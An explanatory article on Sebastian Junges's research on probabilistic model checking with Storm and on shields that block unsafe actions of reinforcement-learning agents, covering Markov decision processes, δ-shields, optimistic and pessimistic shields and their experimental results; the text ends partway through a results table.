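# Sebastian Junges on formal verification and shielding for safe reinforcement learning

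## Junges's career, the Storm model checker and the idea of a shield

Sebastian Junges is a computer scientist at Radboud University in Nijmegen, the Netherlands. He works on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a model of a system has a desired property, and applies it mostly to systems that behave partly at random. Some of his work concerns reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, acts in an environment and gradually learns which behaviour earns the most reward. Junges and his co-authors develop shields for these agents. A shield, computed from a model of the environment, blocks or replaces an agent's unsafe actions while the agent runs.

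These agents need shields because they learn what actions do by trying them, and early in training some of those actions will be harmful. The common remedy is to subtract reward whenever the agent does something unsafe. This makes unsafe actions rarer, but Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review that Junges co-wrote, that it gives no guarantee, even once the agent has stopped experimenting and only does what it has found to work best. Blocking unsafe actions at the moment of choice is more direct, and it is possible to prove things about this approach.

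Junges did his doctorate at RWTH Aachen University under Joost-Pieter Katoen and defended his thesis, on parameter synthesis in Markov models, in February 2020. He then worked as a postdoc in Sanjit Seshia's group at UC Berkeley and has been an assistant professor at Radboud since September 2021. In 2023 he won a Veni grant, a Dutch award for researchers who recently finished their doctorates (VERSEN, 2023). On his home page, Junges calls his research "largely driven by the development and implementation of algorithms". Shielding is a fairly small part of that research, and his list of *Publications* up to 2024 also includes papers on fault trees for vehicle guidance systems, wireless protocols and learning automata from tests.

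### Markov decision processes and minimal risk

Most work on shields uses a model called a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a finite set of states and, in each state, a set of available actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a known probability P(s, a, s′). A policy is a rule for choosing the agent's next action. It may depend on the whole history and may choose at random, though for many questions a policy that depends only on the current state does just as well. Fixing a policy leaves no choices in the model, so every event in it has a definite probability.

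The safety specification marks some states as bad, for example those in which a drone has hit a building. It can also cover requirements that don't concern a single state, such as "reach the target within 30 minutes". An engineer can turn such a requirement into a small automaton that keeps track of the time, combine the automaton with the model, and mark the states where time has run out as bad.

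The minimal risk of a state is the probability of reaching a bad state from there if the agent always takes the safest available action. The minimal risk of an action is that probability if the agent takes the action now and then acts as safely as possible. Both can underestimate the actual risk, because in practice the agent pursues reward and may not act safely.

Computing such probabilities from a model, with a bound on the error, is the business of probabilistic model checking. When the number of remaining steps is fixed, the computation runs backwards. Write R(s, h) for the minimal risk of state s with h steps left. A bad state has R = 1 whatever h is. Any other state has R(s, 0) = 0, because there is no time left for anything to go wrong. For all other cases,

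R(s, h) = min over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · R(s′, h − 1),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. For each action, the model checker averages the risks of the states it may lead to, and then it keeps the smallest average.

Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with a delivery drone on a grid, in a southwest wind that sometimes pushes it off course. If the drone is in the cell directly west of a building and flies east, it is certain to hit the building. If it flies north, it gets past with probability p, and with probability 1 − p the wind carries it northeast into the building. Their equations do not give p a value. If p is 0.9 and we assume, for simplicity, that a drone is safe once it reaches the next row without crashing, then with one step left, flying east has a risk of 1 and flying north has a risk of 0.1. The minimal risk of the cell is therefore 0.1.

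If the drone is one cell further west with two steps left, flying east takes it to the cell just described with probability 0.9 and to the safe row with probability 0.1. The risk is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.09. Flying north always takes it to the safe row, so the risk is 0. The minimal risk of this cell is therefore 0, even though flying east has a minimal risk of 0.09.

The calculation never had to consider a complete route, because each round needs only the numbers from the round before. The work therefore grows linearly with the number of states, actions and steps. The limit on steps, h, also matters because if something can go wrong with a tiny probability at every step, it will go wrong with probability one given unlimited time. Könighofer and colleagues therefore often set h to, for example, the length of the mission or the expected life of the battery.

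### Storm

Two cells are easy to do by hand. For realistic models, Junges and his colleagues have written the probabilistic model checker Storm. Its development began in 2012 at RWTH Aachen, and it has been open source since 2017. Storm's website names five core developers: Christian Hensel (until 2018), Junges, Katoen, Tim Quatmann and Matthias Volk. When they launched the tool, Dehnert, Junges and colleagues (2017) explained in *A STORM is Coming* that they had wanted a platform for trying out new verification algorithms, and that most existing open-source model checkers were not flexible enough. Storm's design therefore lets users swap one equation solver for another, write their models in several languages, and call the fast core from Python, as Hensel, Junges and colleagues (2020) describe in *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm*.

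The most recent account is *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, a March 2026 tutorial by Volk, Heck and colleagues, including Junges. It divides the work into three steps. First, the user describes the model in a compact language, and the software expands the description into an explicit table of states and transition probabilities. Storm then solves the equations for the property in question. Finally, the user can extract further information, most importantly an optimal policy. For a question like minimal risk, this policy is just a list of the best action in each state.

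Their running example is Orchard, a cooperative game for small children. Four trees carry four pieces of fruit each, a different kind on every tree, and a raven starts five steps away. A six-sided die shows one of the four fruits, a basket or the raven. When it shows a fruit, the player picks one piece of that kind if any is left. When it shows the basket, the player may pick any fruit, and when it shows the raven, the bird moves one step closer. The players win if they clear the trees before the raven arrives. The player has a choice only when the die shows the basket, which makes the game a rather good first MDP.

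A reduced version, with two kinds of fruit, two pieces of each and a raven two steps away, has 90 states. Storm computes a winning probability of 0.571 under optimal play. We can check part of this by hand, using a position where three pieces are left, two of one kind and one of the other, and the raven is still two steps away. If the die (four-sided in this version) shows the basket, picking from the fuller tree leaves one piece of each kind and a 19/24 chance of winning. Taking the single piece leaves two of the same kind and a 20/27 chance, which is lower, so the optimal policy picks from the fuller tree. Before the roll, the chance of winning is the average over the four faces, (19/24 + 20/27 + 19/24 + 13/36) / 4 = 145/216, or about 0.67, where 13/36 is the chance of winning once the raven has moved. The calculation is the same as in the drone example, except that it uses the largest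 value instead of the smallest because the players want to reach the target states.

The full game has 22,469 states. At its default precision of one in a million, Storm finds in about 15 milliseconds that the best policy wins with probability 0.6314. When Volk and colleagues loosened the precision to 0.1, Storm returned 0.5815. Both answers are correct within the stated tolerance, but comparing a risk with a limit of a few per cent requires the tighter setting.

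Much of the tutorial goes beyond this basic workflow. Stormvogel, a newer companion library, lets users write the model as ordinary Python code. Storm could not yet handle several objectives at once in 2017, but in the tutorial it searches for the longest expected game among policies that still win at least 60% of the time. The tutorial also covers policies that a person can read. Storm's policy for Orchard turns into a decision tree with 15 layers, which is too big to be readable. After tests for which fruit is most plentiful were added by hand, a related tool called PAYNT found a small tree in less than a minute. Its policy amounts to picking the fruit there is most of.

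The example most relevant to safety concerns the dice. Volk and colleagues allowed each face any probability between 5/36 and 7/36, instead of exactly 1/6. Within those limits, the best winning probability is 0.7961 if the dice favour the players and 0.4315 if the dice are against them. An error of 1/36 in the model matters far more here than the players' decisions. They also hid part of the game from the players. Hiding only the trees does not lower the best winning probability, since a player can keep count. When somebody secretly steals fruit before the start, the best winning probability is 0.6599, against 0.6657 for a player who can see what is missing. The difference is small, but the computation takes much longer, and no algorithm can solve the problem exactly for every model with hidden states.

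### The safety game

Shields started out in hardware design. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) considered circuits that are too complex to verify in full, or whose supplier does not share the source code. They proposed leaving the circuit unchanged and attaching a small component, the shield, to its output. One of their examples is a controller for the traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. The two roads must never both have green, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must have red for a moment before green passes from one road to the other. The controller may use sensors, pedestrian buttons and the weather report, but the shield needs only the three rules. A shield that always showed red would satisfy them, so Bloem and colleagues also required minimum interference, where the shield changes the output only when it must,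 and then as little as possible.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to learning agents in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. Related ideas already existed. Könighofer and colleagues connect shields with supervisory control theory, which studies how a high-level controller can disable actions of a lower-level one. They also credit Nathan Fulton and André Platzer with independently proposing a similar approach that uses a theorem prover.

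What Alshiekh and colleagues built is a classical shield, one meant to ensure that the agent never reaches a bad state. To compute it they drop the probabilities from the model and treat the environment as an opponent. The agent picks an action, the environment picks any one of the outcomes that the model allows, and the agent loses if the play ever reaches a bad state. This is a safety game, and there is a simple way to solve it:

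1. Start with the set of bad states.
2. Add every state in which, whatever the agent does, the environment has a reply that leads into the set.
3. Repeat until a round adds nothing new.

The states in the final set are dangerous because the environment can force a crash from any of them. The other states form the winning region, and each has at least one action that keeps the agent inside the region whatever the environment does. The shield permits exactly those actions. The procedure takes time proportional to the size of the game graph.

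In the drone example, the cell next to the building enters the set in the first round, since the wind can push the drone into the building whether it flies north or east. This cell had a minimal risk of 0.1 above, but it would enter the set even if the wind blew that way only once in a million flights. The main complaint against classical shields is that they treat improbable events like likely ones, so they can be much too cautious. If the agent starts in a dangerous state, no such shield exists. Shields that tolerate some risk are one response.

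Solving the game lets the shield block actions that could lead to a violation later. Alshiekh and colleagues show this with a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open, up to 1 litre flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The resulting game has 602 states. The shield they computed from it prevents the valve from opening above a level of 93, a threshold that was not in the specification, because three seconds of inflow with no outflow could add 6 litres.

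They also proved that the shield forbids no more than it has to. For every action it disables, there is some environment consistent with the model in which the action would lead to a violation with positive probability, whatever the agent did afterwards. Both this result and the safety guarantee apply only to environments consistent with the model. The model may be coarse, but it has to include everything the real environment can do that matters for safety. If it wrongly lists a state as harmless, the shield will let the agent enter it. Könighofer and colleagues add that a shield can keep a drone out of every state labelled "collision" and still do nothing about a camera that mistakes one object for another.

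### Shielding before or after the choice

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. In pre-shielding, the shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. In post-shielding, the agent chooses freely, and the shield replaces the chosen action if it is unsafe. With a classical shield, both approaches give the same safety guarantee, but their effects on learning can differ considerably.

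Pre-shielding leaves the final decision with the learning algorithm. It is easy to set up when the algorithm has a version that accepts a list of forbidden actions, as several popular ones do, and awkward otherwise. Post-shielding works with almost any agent, including one that has finished training. But it can slow down exploration, since the shield blocks some of the actions the agent would have tried. It can also lead the agent to credit a reward to the action it chose when the reward came from the action the shield substituted. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the reward to the executed action.

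Alshiekh and colleagues considered two ways to train the agent on an action that the shield has replaced. One is to penalize the rejected action, so that the agent learns to avoid it without ever executing it. The other is to give it the same reward as its replacement, so the agent has no reason to avoid it. Neither scheme guarantees that the trained policy is free of unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training. The researchers also let the agent rank several actions instead of choosing one, and the shield then executes the highest-ranked safe action. In one of their grid worlds, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the optimal path, while agents that chose a single action or received penalties found worse ones.

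Learning algorithms that converge on ordinary MDPs still converge with a shield attached, as long as the shield does not change over time, because the shield and the environment together form another MDP. This does not guarantee fast learning, however. A shield often helps because the agent wastes no time in parts of the environment where it would only crash. It can also hurt, because an agent may learn something useful from unsafe states, and a strict shield may keep it away from good behaviour near them.

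The 2025 review includes a demonstration in which the shield helped. Könighofer and colleagues put two drones in a grid world with buildings. The agent controlled one drone and had to deliver a package. In the shield's model, they assumed that the other drone was trying to hit the agent's drone, so that the guarantee would hold however the other drone behaved. The agent received a reward for reaching the target, a penalty for each safety violation and a small penalty for every step. They used pre-shielding and compared agents with and without the shield over about 120,000 steps, averaging the results over five runs.

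The shielded agent never violated safety. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and reached a similar reward, but it committed many violations while learning, and the shielded agent converged in a fraction of the time. The theory predicts no violations in a grid world whose rules the researchers knew exactly, so that result mostly confirms that the software works. The faster learning did not follow from any theorem. Könighofer and colleagues attribute it to the task, in which the hard part was avoiding the other drone. Because the shield handled that from the first step, the agent had little to learn except the way to the target.

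## Permissive policies and the probabilistic shields of 2020

A classical shield can be so cautious that it blocks almost everything the agent tries to do. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in a corridor of 5 by 3 cells with slippery floors and a pit. An agent trained purely for reward fell into the pit with probability 0.125. Under a classical shield it never fell in, but the shield allowed only 2% of the actions it chose. How much the shield restricts the agent depends heavily on the environment, as the shield allowed 21% of the chosen actions in a model of drone delivery and 77% in a model of power management.

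Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* that sometimes no policy is free of risk. For example, a sensor may fail occasionally. A model in which it never fails is too optimistic, but if the shield has to assume that it can fail at any moment, there may be no safe action left. Könighofer and colleagues suggest giving such failures a probability and keeping the probability of reaching a bad state low.

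Junges has worked on two ways of doing this. On his page *Runtime Assurance and Enforcement*, he writes that a 2016 paper applied the idea "rigorously" and that a 2020 paper relaxed some assumptions to improve scalability.

### Learning inside a permissive policy

Junges, Jansen and colleagues presented the 2016 method in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (2015), which appeared at the verification conference TACAS the following year. In one of their examples, a robot must cross a grid while a janitor moves around at random. The fuel each move uses depends on the surface, which the robot discovers only by driving over it. The designers know everything that matters for safety, namely the map and the probabilities of the janitor's movements, as well as a lower and an upper limit on the fuel each move uses. The task is to find the policy that uses the least fuel while keeping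 the probability of a collision within the safety threshold ν.

If the costs were known too, a model checker could solve the whole problem before the robot moved. Since they aren't, the robot has to learn them while staying safe.

The solution is to let the robot learn inside a permissive policy, which gives a set of allowed actions for each state rather than choosing one, as an ordinary policy does. A permissive policy is safe if the probability of reaching a bad state is at most ν whichever allowed actions the agent picks. Dräger, Forejt and colleagues had developed such policies in *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (2015) to make controllers more flexible, for instance when an action unexpectedly becomes unavailable.

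A single permissive policy cannot always contain every safe policy without also allowing an unsafe one. Suppose the agent first chooses between actions a and b. Action a leads to a second choice with probability 0.6, and b leads there with probability 0.4. At the second choice, action c leads to the bad state with probability 0.6, and d with probability 0.4. In all other cases the agent is safe. If ν is 0.3, then a followed by c is too risky, at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The other three combinations are safe, with risks of 0.24, 0.24 and 0.16. Together they use all four actions, so a permissive policy that contains all three must also allow a followed by c.

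So a permissive policy must exclude either a or c, and the optimal safe policy may require the excluded one. Junges and colleagues proved that the number of such conflicts can grow exponentially with the number of states. In the family of models they used for the proof, a chain of 20 choices has at least 184,756 conflicts.

They therefore compute one permissive policy at a time:

1. Find a safe permissive policy that has not come up before.
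2. Let the robot learn inside it. The robot discovers the costs of the moves it tries and finds the cheapest policy that the permissive policy allows.
3. Compute the lowest expected cost in the whole model, ignoring safety and using the known lower limit for every move the robot hasn't tried. No safe policy can be cheaper than this.
4. Stop if the best policy so far is cheap enough, or if its cost equals the lower bound. Otherwise, rule out the policy just learned and go back to step 1.

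In the worst case, this method goes through every safe policy, so it is certain to find the best one eventually. The version Junges and colleagues implemented considers only policies that don't choose at random, although a random choice can sometimes perform better and still be safe.

For step 1 they used an SMT solver, a program that looks for values of true-or-false and numerical variables that satisfy a list of constraints. A variable y(s, a) records whether the permissive policy allows action a in state s, and a number p(s) stands for the risk from state s. There are four constraints:

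- p(s) ≤ ν for the initial state
- p(s) = 1 for every bad state
- at least one y(s, a) is true in every state
- if y(s, a) is true, then p(s) ≥ Σ P(s, a, s′) · p(s′)

The last constraint resembles the equation for minimal risk, except that p(s) must be at least as high as the risk of the riskiest allowed action instead of the safest. In the example above, allowing a, b and d gives a risk of 0.4 at the second choice and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 at the start, which is within the threshold. Adding c raises the risk at the start to 0.36, so the solver rejects the combination.

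Any solution of these constraints is safe, but it may allow very few actions. Dräger and colleagues had addressed this by attaching a penalty to every blocked action and minimizing the total. They also proved that the problem is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm for it is known. Junges and colleagues accepted solutions that might not reach the minimum. Their prototype starts from some solution and adds actions until the constraints permit no more. They chose the SMT solver because they could add constraints between rounds without restarting the computation.

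The experiments ran on a laptop. In a janitor model with 625 states and a threshold of 0.1, the first permissive policy took 813 seconds to compute. The robot then learned a policy with a cost of 88.6, which was the best possible, but the method could not confirm this because its lower bound was 84. Computing a second permissive policy took another half hour and changed neither number. The method did better on a 455-state model of a sawmill that must follow a straight line, where 41 seconds of computation narrowed the best cost to between 715.4 and 717.1.

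The hardest case was an explorer that must not travel too far without contacting its controller. In a model with 1,495 states, the cost fell from 163.1 in the first round to 78.2 in the seventh, after 22 minutes. The true optimum was 72.9. The lower bound stayed at 0.42 throughout because an explorer that never communicates uses hardly any energy, and the bound does not take into account that this is unsafe.

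Junges and colleagues also found that the number of allowed actions is a misleading measure of permissiveness. A solver can score well by confining the agent to a few states and allowing every action in the states the agent can no longer reach. In *Safety-constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs*, a talk on the same work, Jansen (2016) illustrated this with a mouse that may do anything except get to the cheese. Requiring the solver to keep the goal reachable would help, but this requirement slowed the computation drastically.

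None of these models had more than 1,500 states. Minimal risk is far easier to compute, and in 2026 Heck and colleagues computed it in less than a second for models of up to 87,000 states. Permissive policies are harder to compute because allowing an action in one state can make an action in another state unacceptable.

### The δ-shield

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, did away with these dependencies. Junges was one of the five authors. Their δ-shield looks only at the current state and compares each action with the safest one available there. If r(s, a) is the minimal risk of action a in state s, the shield allows a when

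δ · r(s, a) ≤ min over actions a′ of r(s, a′).

The number δ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose it is 0.5 and three actions have minimal risks of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10. Multiplying these risks by δ gives 0.01, 0.015 and 0.05. The shield blocks only the third action, because 0.05 is more than 0.02, the risk of the safest action. With a δ of 0.5, the shield therefore allows actions with up to twice the risk of the safest one. A higher δ makes the shield stricter. At 0.8 it would also block the second action, because 0.8 × 0.03 = 0.024. At 1 it allows only the safest actions, and at 0 it blocks nothing.

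A relative rule has the advantage of always leaving the agent an action to take. If the safest action in some state has a risk of 0.2, a fixed limit of 0.05 would block every action, while the δ-shield still allows the safest one and any others that are not much worse. Because the safest action is always available, the shield never changes the minimal risk of a state.

The rule is less sensible when the safest action has no risk. Any multiple of zero is zero, so the shield then blocks every action with any risk, unless δ is 0. In all four models that Heck and colleagues tested in 2026, the agent could avoid the bad states completely, and the δ-shield was exactly as restrictive as a classical shield.

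The δ-shield also does not limit the total risk of a run, because it evaluates each action as if the agent will act as safely as possible from then on. A permissive policy limits the total by counting earlier risks toward the limit even when nothing went wrong, which Könighofer and colleagues consider rather conservative.

### Making the model small enough

Jansen and colleagues tested the δ-shield on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. To model the ghosts, they watched each one in small mazes and counted how often it turned each way, depending on roughly where Pac-Man was (near or far, north or south). They used these frequencies as probabilities and assumed that the same probabilities would hold in bigger mazes.

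A full model of the classic maze has about 10^50 states, mostly because each dot can be present or eaten, which doubles the number of combinations. The dots affect the score but not whether a ghost catches Pac-Man, and leaving them out reduces the model to about 10^12 states. This is still far too many to analyse at once, so Jansen and colleagues made three further simplifications.

They looked only ten steps ahead. This short horizon keeps the risks from climbing towards one and limits how much errors in the learned ghost model can build up. It also lets the computation ignore any ghost too far away to reach Pac-Man within ten steps.

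They also computed the shield separately for each state, which is possible because blocking actions in one state doesn't change the minimal risk of any other. Each computation involves a model of about a million states, which Storm can handle, and several can run in parallel.

Finally, they treated the ghosts one at a time and combined the results. If one ghost catches Pac-Man with probability 0.1 and another with probability 0.2, and the two events are independent, the probability that at least one catches it is 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.28. Treating the ghosts separately saves a lot of work, but it can underestimate the danger. If ghosts approach Pac-Man from both ends of a corridor, it could escape either ghost if that were the only one, but it can't escape both.

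Computing the shield for the largest maze took 269,426 runs of the model checker and about five and a half hours on a single processor core. The finished shield is fast to use because the program only looks up the risks in a table. Changing δ during play requires no new model checking.

By 2025, Könighofer and colleagues could report shielding methods for environments with billions of states. They add that real applications may need far more states, and that a model can be too large even after the designers remove everything irrelevant to safety.

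### Pac-Man and the warehouse

These 2020 experiments used a simple learning agent. Its inputs were the distance to the nearest dot, whether a collision with a ghost was imminent and whether a ghost was one step away. It earned 10 points for a dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and it lost 1 point per step and 500 when a ghost caught it. Jansen and colleagues trained it for 300 episodes with and without the shield, and recorded the average score and the share of games it won during training.

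| Maze | Ghosts | Time to compute the shield | Score without shield | Score with shield | Win rate without shield | Win rate with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 10 minutes | −360 | 535 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 18 minutes | −196 | 254 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 61 minutes | −221 | −41 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 5.5 hours | −129 | 340 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With one ghost, the difference is very large. With four, the shielded agent still won practically no games, but it survived much longer. Since nearly every game ended with the 500-point penalty, an average score of 340 means that it must have collected more than 800 points' worth of dots before losing. Jansen and colleagues attribute the losses to the horizon, because three or four ghosts can surround Pac-Man in a way that a ten-step calculation detects too late. Treating the ghosts separately may well have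 contributed, since that approach misses the danger of being surrounded.

These numbers also somewhat overstate the shield's benefit. The agent could hardly see beyond the next step, so the shield gave it ten steps of planning that it could not do otherwise. An agent with a better view of the maze would probably have gained less.

The second test took place in a simulated warehouse, where the agent drove a forklift and had to deliver packages without hitting other forklifts. The area around the exit, where all the forklifts had to go, was the most dangerous. Jansen and colleagues shielded only the crossings closest to the exit and varied how many. The agent completed 16% of its episodes successfully without a shield, 31% with two crossings shielded, 59% with four, and 71% with eight. Shielding more than eight made little difference. In an environment like this, a shield can prevent many collisions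 without covering most of the map.

### Risk limits and exploration

Both of these tests compared a shield with no shield. A demonstration in the 2025 review by Könighofer and colleagues also compares different amounts of permitted risk. A drone has to deliver a package without hitting a building, and in each cell there is a 5% chance that the wind pushes it in a given direction. Instead of δ, their shield uses a fixed limit of 0, 0.03 or 0.05, and it allows an action if the minimal risk of a crash within the next 20 steps is no more than that limit. If no action qualifies, a shield of this kind needs a fallback, such as landing or taking the safest action available.

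A lower limit led to fewer crashes during training. But with a limit of 0.03 or 0.05, the agent learned faster and ended with a higher reward than it did with a limit of 0 or no shield.

The drone's routes help to explain this. Without a shield, it learned to take the shortest route, through a narrow gap close to the buildings. With a limit of 0.03 or 0.05, it still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further away from them. With a limit of 0, it had to fly all the way around, which lowered its reward. The two intermediate limits removed the most dangerous routes from the search and left the good ones in. The experiment used one small grid world, and the best limit could be quite different elsewhere, but it shows that the strictest shield can be worse for learning than a slightly looser one.

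Jansen and colleagues had already discussed this trade-off in 2020. They suggested that accepting small risks early on may help the agent explore efficiently and so reduce the risk in the long run. To correct for a shield that is too strict, their method lowers δ slightly when the agent's score stops improving, which allows more actions, and restores the old value once there is progress again. Könighofer and colleagues describe a similar scheme that relaxes the limit as the agent becomes more competent and tightens it if the agent starts to approach dangerous areas. However, the proof that shielded learning still converges assumes a fixed shield, so it does not cover shields adjusted in this way.

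## What a probabilistic shield can guarantee

An agent that keeps taking small risks can pass the δ-shield's test at every step and still exceed the safety threshold over the whole run. The same is true of the fixed-limit shield in the drone demonstration.

Jansen and colleagues conceded this when they introduced the δ-shield. They also considered a stricter version that would evaluate each action assuming the worst possible later choices. A limit on the resulting value would hold whatever the agent did next. But in some states no action might meet the limit, so the shield could be too restrictive to be useful.

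Könighofer and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical agent that repeatedly chooses between action A and a riskier action B. The probability of reaching a bad state within four steps must not exceed 0.1, and any policy that takes B at most once meets this requirement. The shield could allow B every time, because the agent can still meet the requirement by choosing A from then on. It could allow B only if the agent has not taken it before, which is how permissive policies work. Or it could always block B, but in other models a rule this strict would block every action even though safe policies exist.

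They prefer to allow B every time, but they acknowledge that the agent may then take B at every step and violate the requirement. If B leads to a bad state with probability 0.1 each time, an agent that takes it four times in a row reaches a bad state with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34.

Heck and colleagues give an example with three states in a row. In each of the first two, the agent can take a careful action, which always leads to the next state, or a risky one, which leads to the bad state with probability 0.1 and otherwise to the next state. The only action in the third state leads to the bad state with probability 0.1. The minimal risk is therefore 0.1 in all three states. The safety threshold is 0.2.

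In the first state, the risky action has a minimal risk of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. A δ-shield with δ = 0.5 allows it because half of this risk, 0.095, is below the careful action's risk of 0.1. The numbers in the second state are the same, so the shield allows the risky action there too. An agent that takes the risky action in both states has a total risk of 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, well above the threshold.

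Changing δ does not help. For δ up to about 0.526, the shield allows both risky actions, and above that it blocks both, although taking just one would be acceptable. A fixed limit on minimal risk has the same problem, with the switch at 0.19. Whether the risky action is acceptable in the second state depends on what the agent did in the first, and neither kind of shield records that.

### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

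Heck and colleagues therefore allow a shield to use the complete history of the run, including the probabilities with which the agent chose its earlier actions. They then ask for two properties:

- **Strong safety:** whatever policy the agent follows, its risk with the shield attached is at most the threshold ν.
- **Strong permissiveness:** if a policy is already safe without a shield, the shield never changes any of its choices.

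When ν is 0, the classical shield has both properties. Heck and colleagues proved that for every threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP with only five states in which no shield has both.

In the proof, ν = 0.5 and a coin flip sends the agent to a left or right room. Each room has a safe action and a fatal one that always leads to the bad state. A policy that picks the fatal action in only one room has a risk of 0.5, so it is safe, but picking it in both rooms raises the risk to 1.

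Suppose the agent is in the left room and proposes the fatal action. It may be following a policy that would have picked the safe action in the right room. That policy is safe, so a strongly permissive shield must allow the action. The same reasoning applies in the right room, so the shield never blocks the fatal action, and an agent that picks it in both rooms is certain to reach the bad state.

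For other thresholds, the first step needs different probabilities. With ν = 0.1, for instance, it could lead to the bad state with probability 0.05, to each room with probability 0.05, and otherwise to safety. One fatal action then gives a total risk of exactly 0.1, and two give 0.15.

The conflict in the earlier example with actions a to d is less serious, because it arises only for permissive policies without memory. A shield with memory can block c only after the agent has taken a, which resolves the conflict at least for agents that don't choose at random. Memory doesn't help in the coin-flip example, because the missing information is about a room the agent never entered.

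### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

A shield therefore has to assume something about what the agent would have done elsewhere. Heck and colleagues define one shield for each extreme of this assumption.

The optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible everywhere else. It keeps a running total of the risk that the agent has added:

incurred risk = Σ Pr(path up to step k) · (minimal risk of the choice at step k − minimal risk of the state at step k)

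The agent may take any action that keeps this total at or below ν minus the minimal risk at the start. When every riskier action would exceed that limit, only the safest actions remain. In the three-state example, the limit is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The first risky action adds 0.19 − 0.1 = 0.09, so the shield allows it. The second would add another 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081 and bring the total to 0.171, so the shield blocks it.

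This is the right decision, but the optimistic shield fails in the coin-flip example. There the agent can add 0.5 to the risk, and the fatal action in either room adds exactly 0.5, so the shield allows the fatal action in both rooms. The shield is strongly permissive but only weakly safe. Weak safety means that the choices observed in any one run are consistent with some safe policy.

The pessimistic shield assumes that the agent acts as dangerously as possible everywhere else, so it allows a risky action only after the agent has made enough safe choices. The highest possible risk in the three-state example is 0.271, and the agent first has to lower it by 0.071. Taking the careful action in the first state lowers it by 0.081, to 0.19, and the agent can then take any action. If the agent proposes the risky action first, that action would not lower the risk, so the shield substitutes the careful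 one.

This shield is strongly safe but only weakly permissive, because it can block a choice whenever the run so far is consistent with some unsafe policy. In the coin-flip example, it blocks the fatal action in both rooms, although allowing it in one room would still satisfy the specification.

Both shields need little computation, because a program only has to update one total at each step. The δ-shield has neither of the weak properties. If the threshold is 0.2 and the agent has two actions with minimal risks of 0.2 and 0.3, a δ-shield with δ = 0.5 allows the second action, after which no policy can meet the threshold. In another model, the same shield may block a choice even though every possible policy is safe.

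### Building a shield from experience

A less cautious shield sets in advance where the agent may take risks. In the coin-flip example, it could allow the fatal action in only one of the two rooms, or allow it with a probability of up to 0.3 in the left room and 0.7 in the right. Heck and colleagues call such a shield saturated, because it is safe but would become unsafe if it allowed any further policy. They proved that every MDP has at least one saturated shield, but they have no general algorithm for finding one.

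They approach one gradually, using a record of what an agent has tried to do:

1. Start with the classical shield, or with one that allows only the safest actions if some risk is unavoidable.
2. Take the next entry in the record, which consists of a history and the choice that the agent proposed after it.
3. Compute the highest risk that any policy could have if the shield also allowed this choice after this history.
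4. If that risk is at most ν, add the permission. Otherwise leave the shield as it was.
5. Return to step 2.

The shield is safe at every stage and becomes more permissive with more data, but what it allows depends on the order of the record. If the fatal action in the left room comes first, the shield will allow it and reject the one in the right room, even if the agent could have earned far more reward there. The procedure never withdraws a permission, so an unhelpful early choice can use up risk the agent would later need for a better one.

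The offline version builds the shield from an existing log, while the online version needs no data in advance. The online version begins as the classical shield, records what the agent proposes during an episode, and adds the permissions it can before the next episode. It therefore blocks each new risky choice the first time the agent proposes it, even if the choice would have been acceptable.

Heck and colleagues proved that it is unsafe to update the shield at every step, even though doing so would let the agent take an acceptable action immediately. The coin-flip example again shows why. If the agent lands in the left room and proposes the fatal action, the highest possible risk from allowing it there is 0.5, so the update goes through. If it lands in the right room, the shield has no record of the left one, so the same calculation allows the update there too. Each updated shield would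 be safe if it had been in place from the start. But which one the agent gets depends on the coin flip, and the agent reaches the bad state either way.

Updating between episodes avoids this because the shield is fixed before the coin flip. Once it allows the fatal action on the left, it blocks the one on the right in every later episode, and the risk of each episode stays at or below 0.5.

### How much the new shields allow

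Heck and colleagues tested their shields on the corridor with the pit, the power-management model and two drone-delivery models, which range from 15 to about 87,000 states. They used three agents in each model: a greedy agent that maximized reward and ignored safety, a timid agent that had learned from rewards favouring safe choices, and an agent that chose at random. They also used three thresholds for each model, which gave 36 combinations of model, agent and threshold. They measured the probability of reaching a bad state within 50 steps and the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

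The ordinary δ-shield behaved exactly like a classical shield in these models, so it is more interesting to compare the classical shield with an additive δ-shield. An additive δ-shield limits the difference, rather than the ratio, between an action's risk and the safest action's risk. The table gives six of the combinations, and the classical shield kept the risk at zero in all of them.

| Model and agent | Threshold | Risk without shield | Allowed by classical shield | Additive δ-shield: risk, allowed | Online shield: risk, allowed |
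|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management, greedy | 0.05 | 0.479 | 77% | 0.479, about 100% | 0.047, 84% |
| Corridor, greedy | 0.1 | 0.125 | 2% | 0.000, 2% | 0.100, 20% |
| Small drone model, greedy | 0.2 | 0.240 | 21% | 0.240, about 100% | 0.160, 54% |
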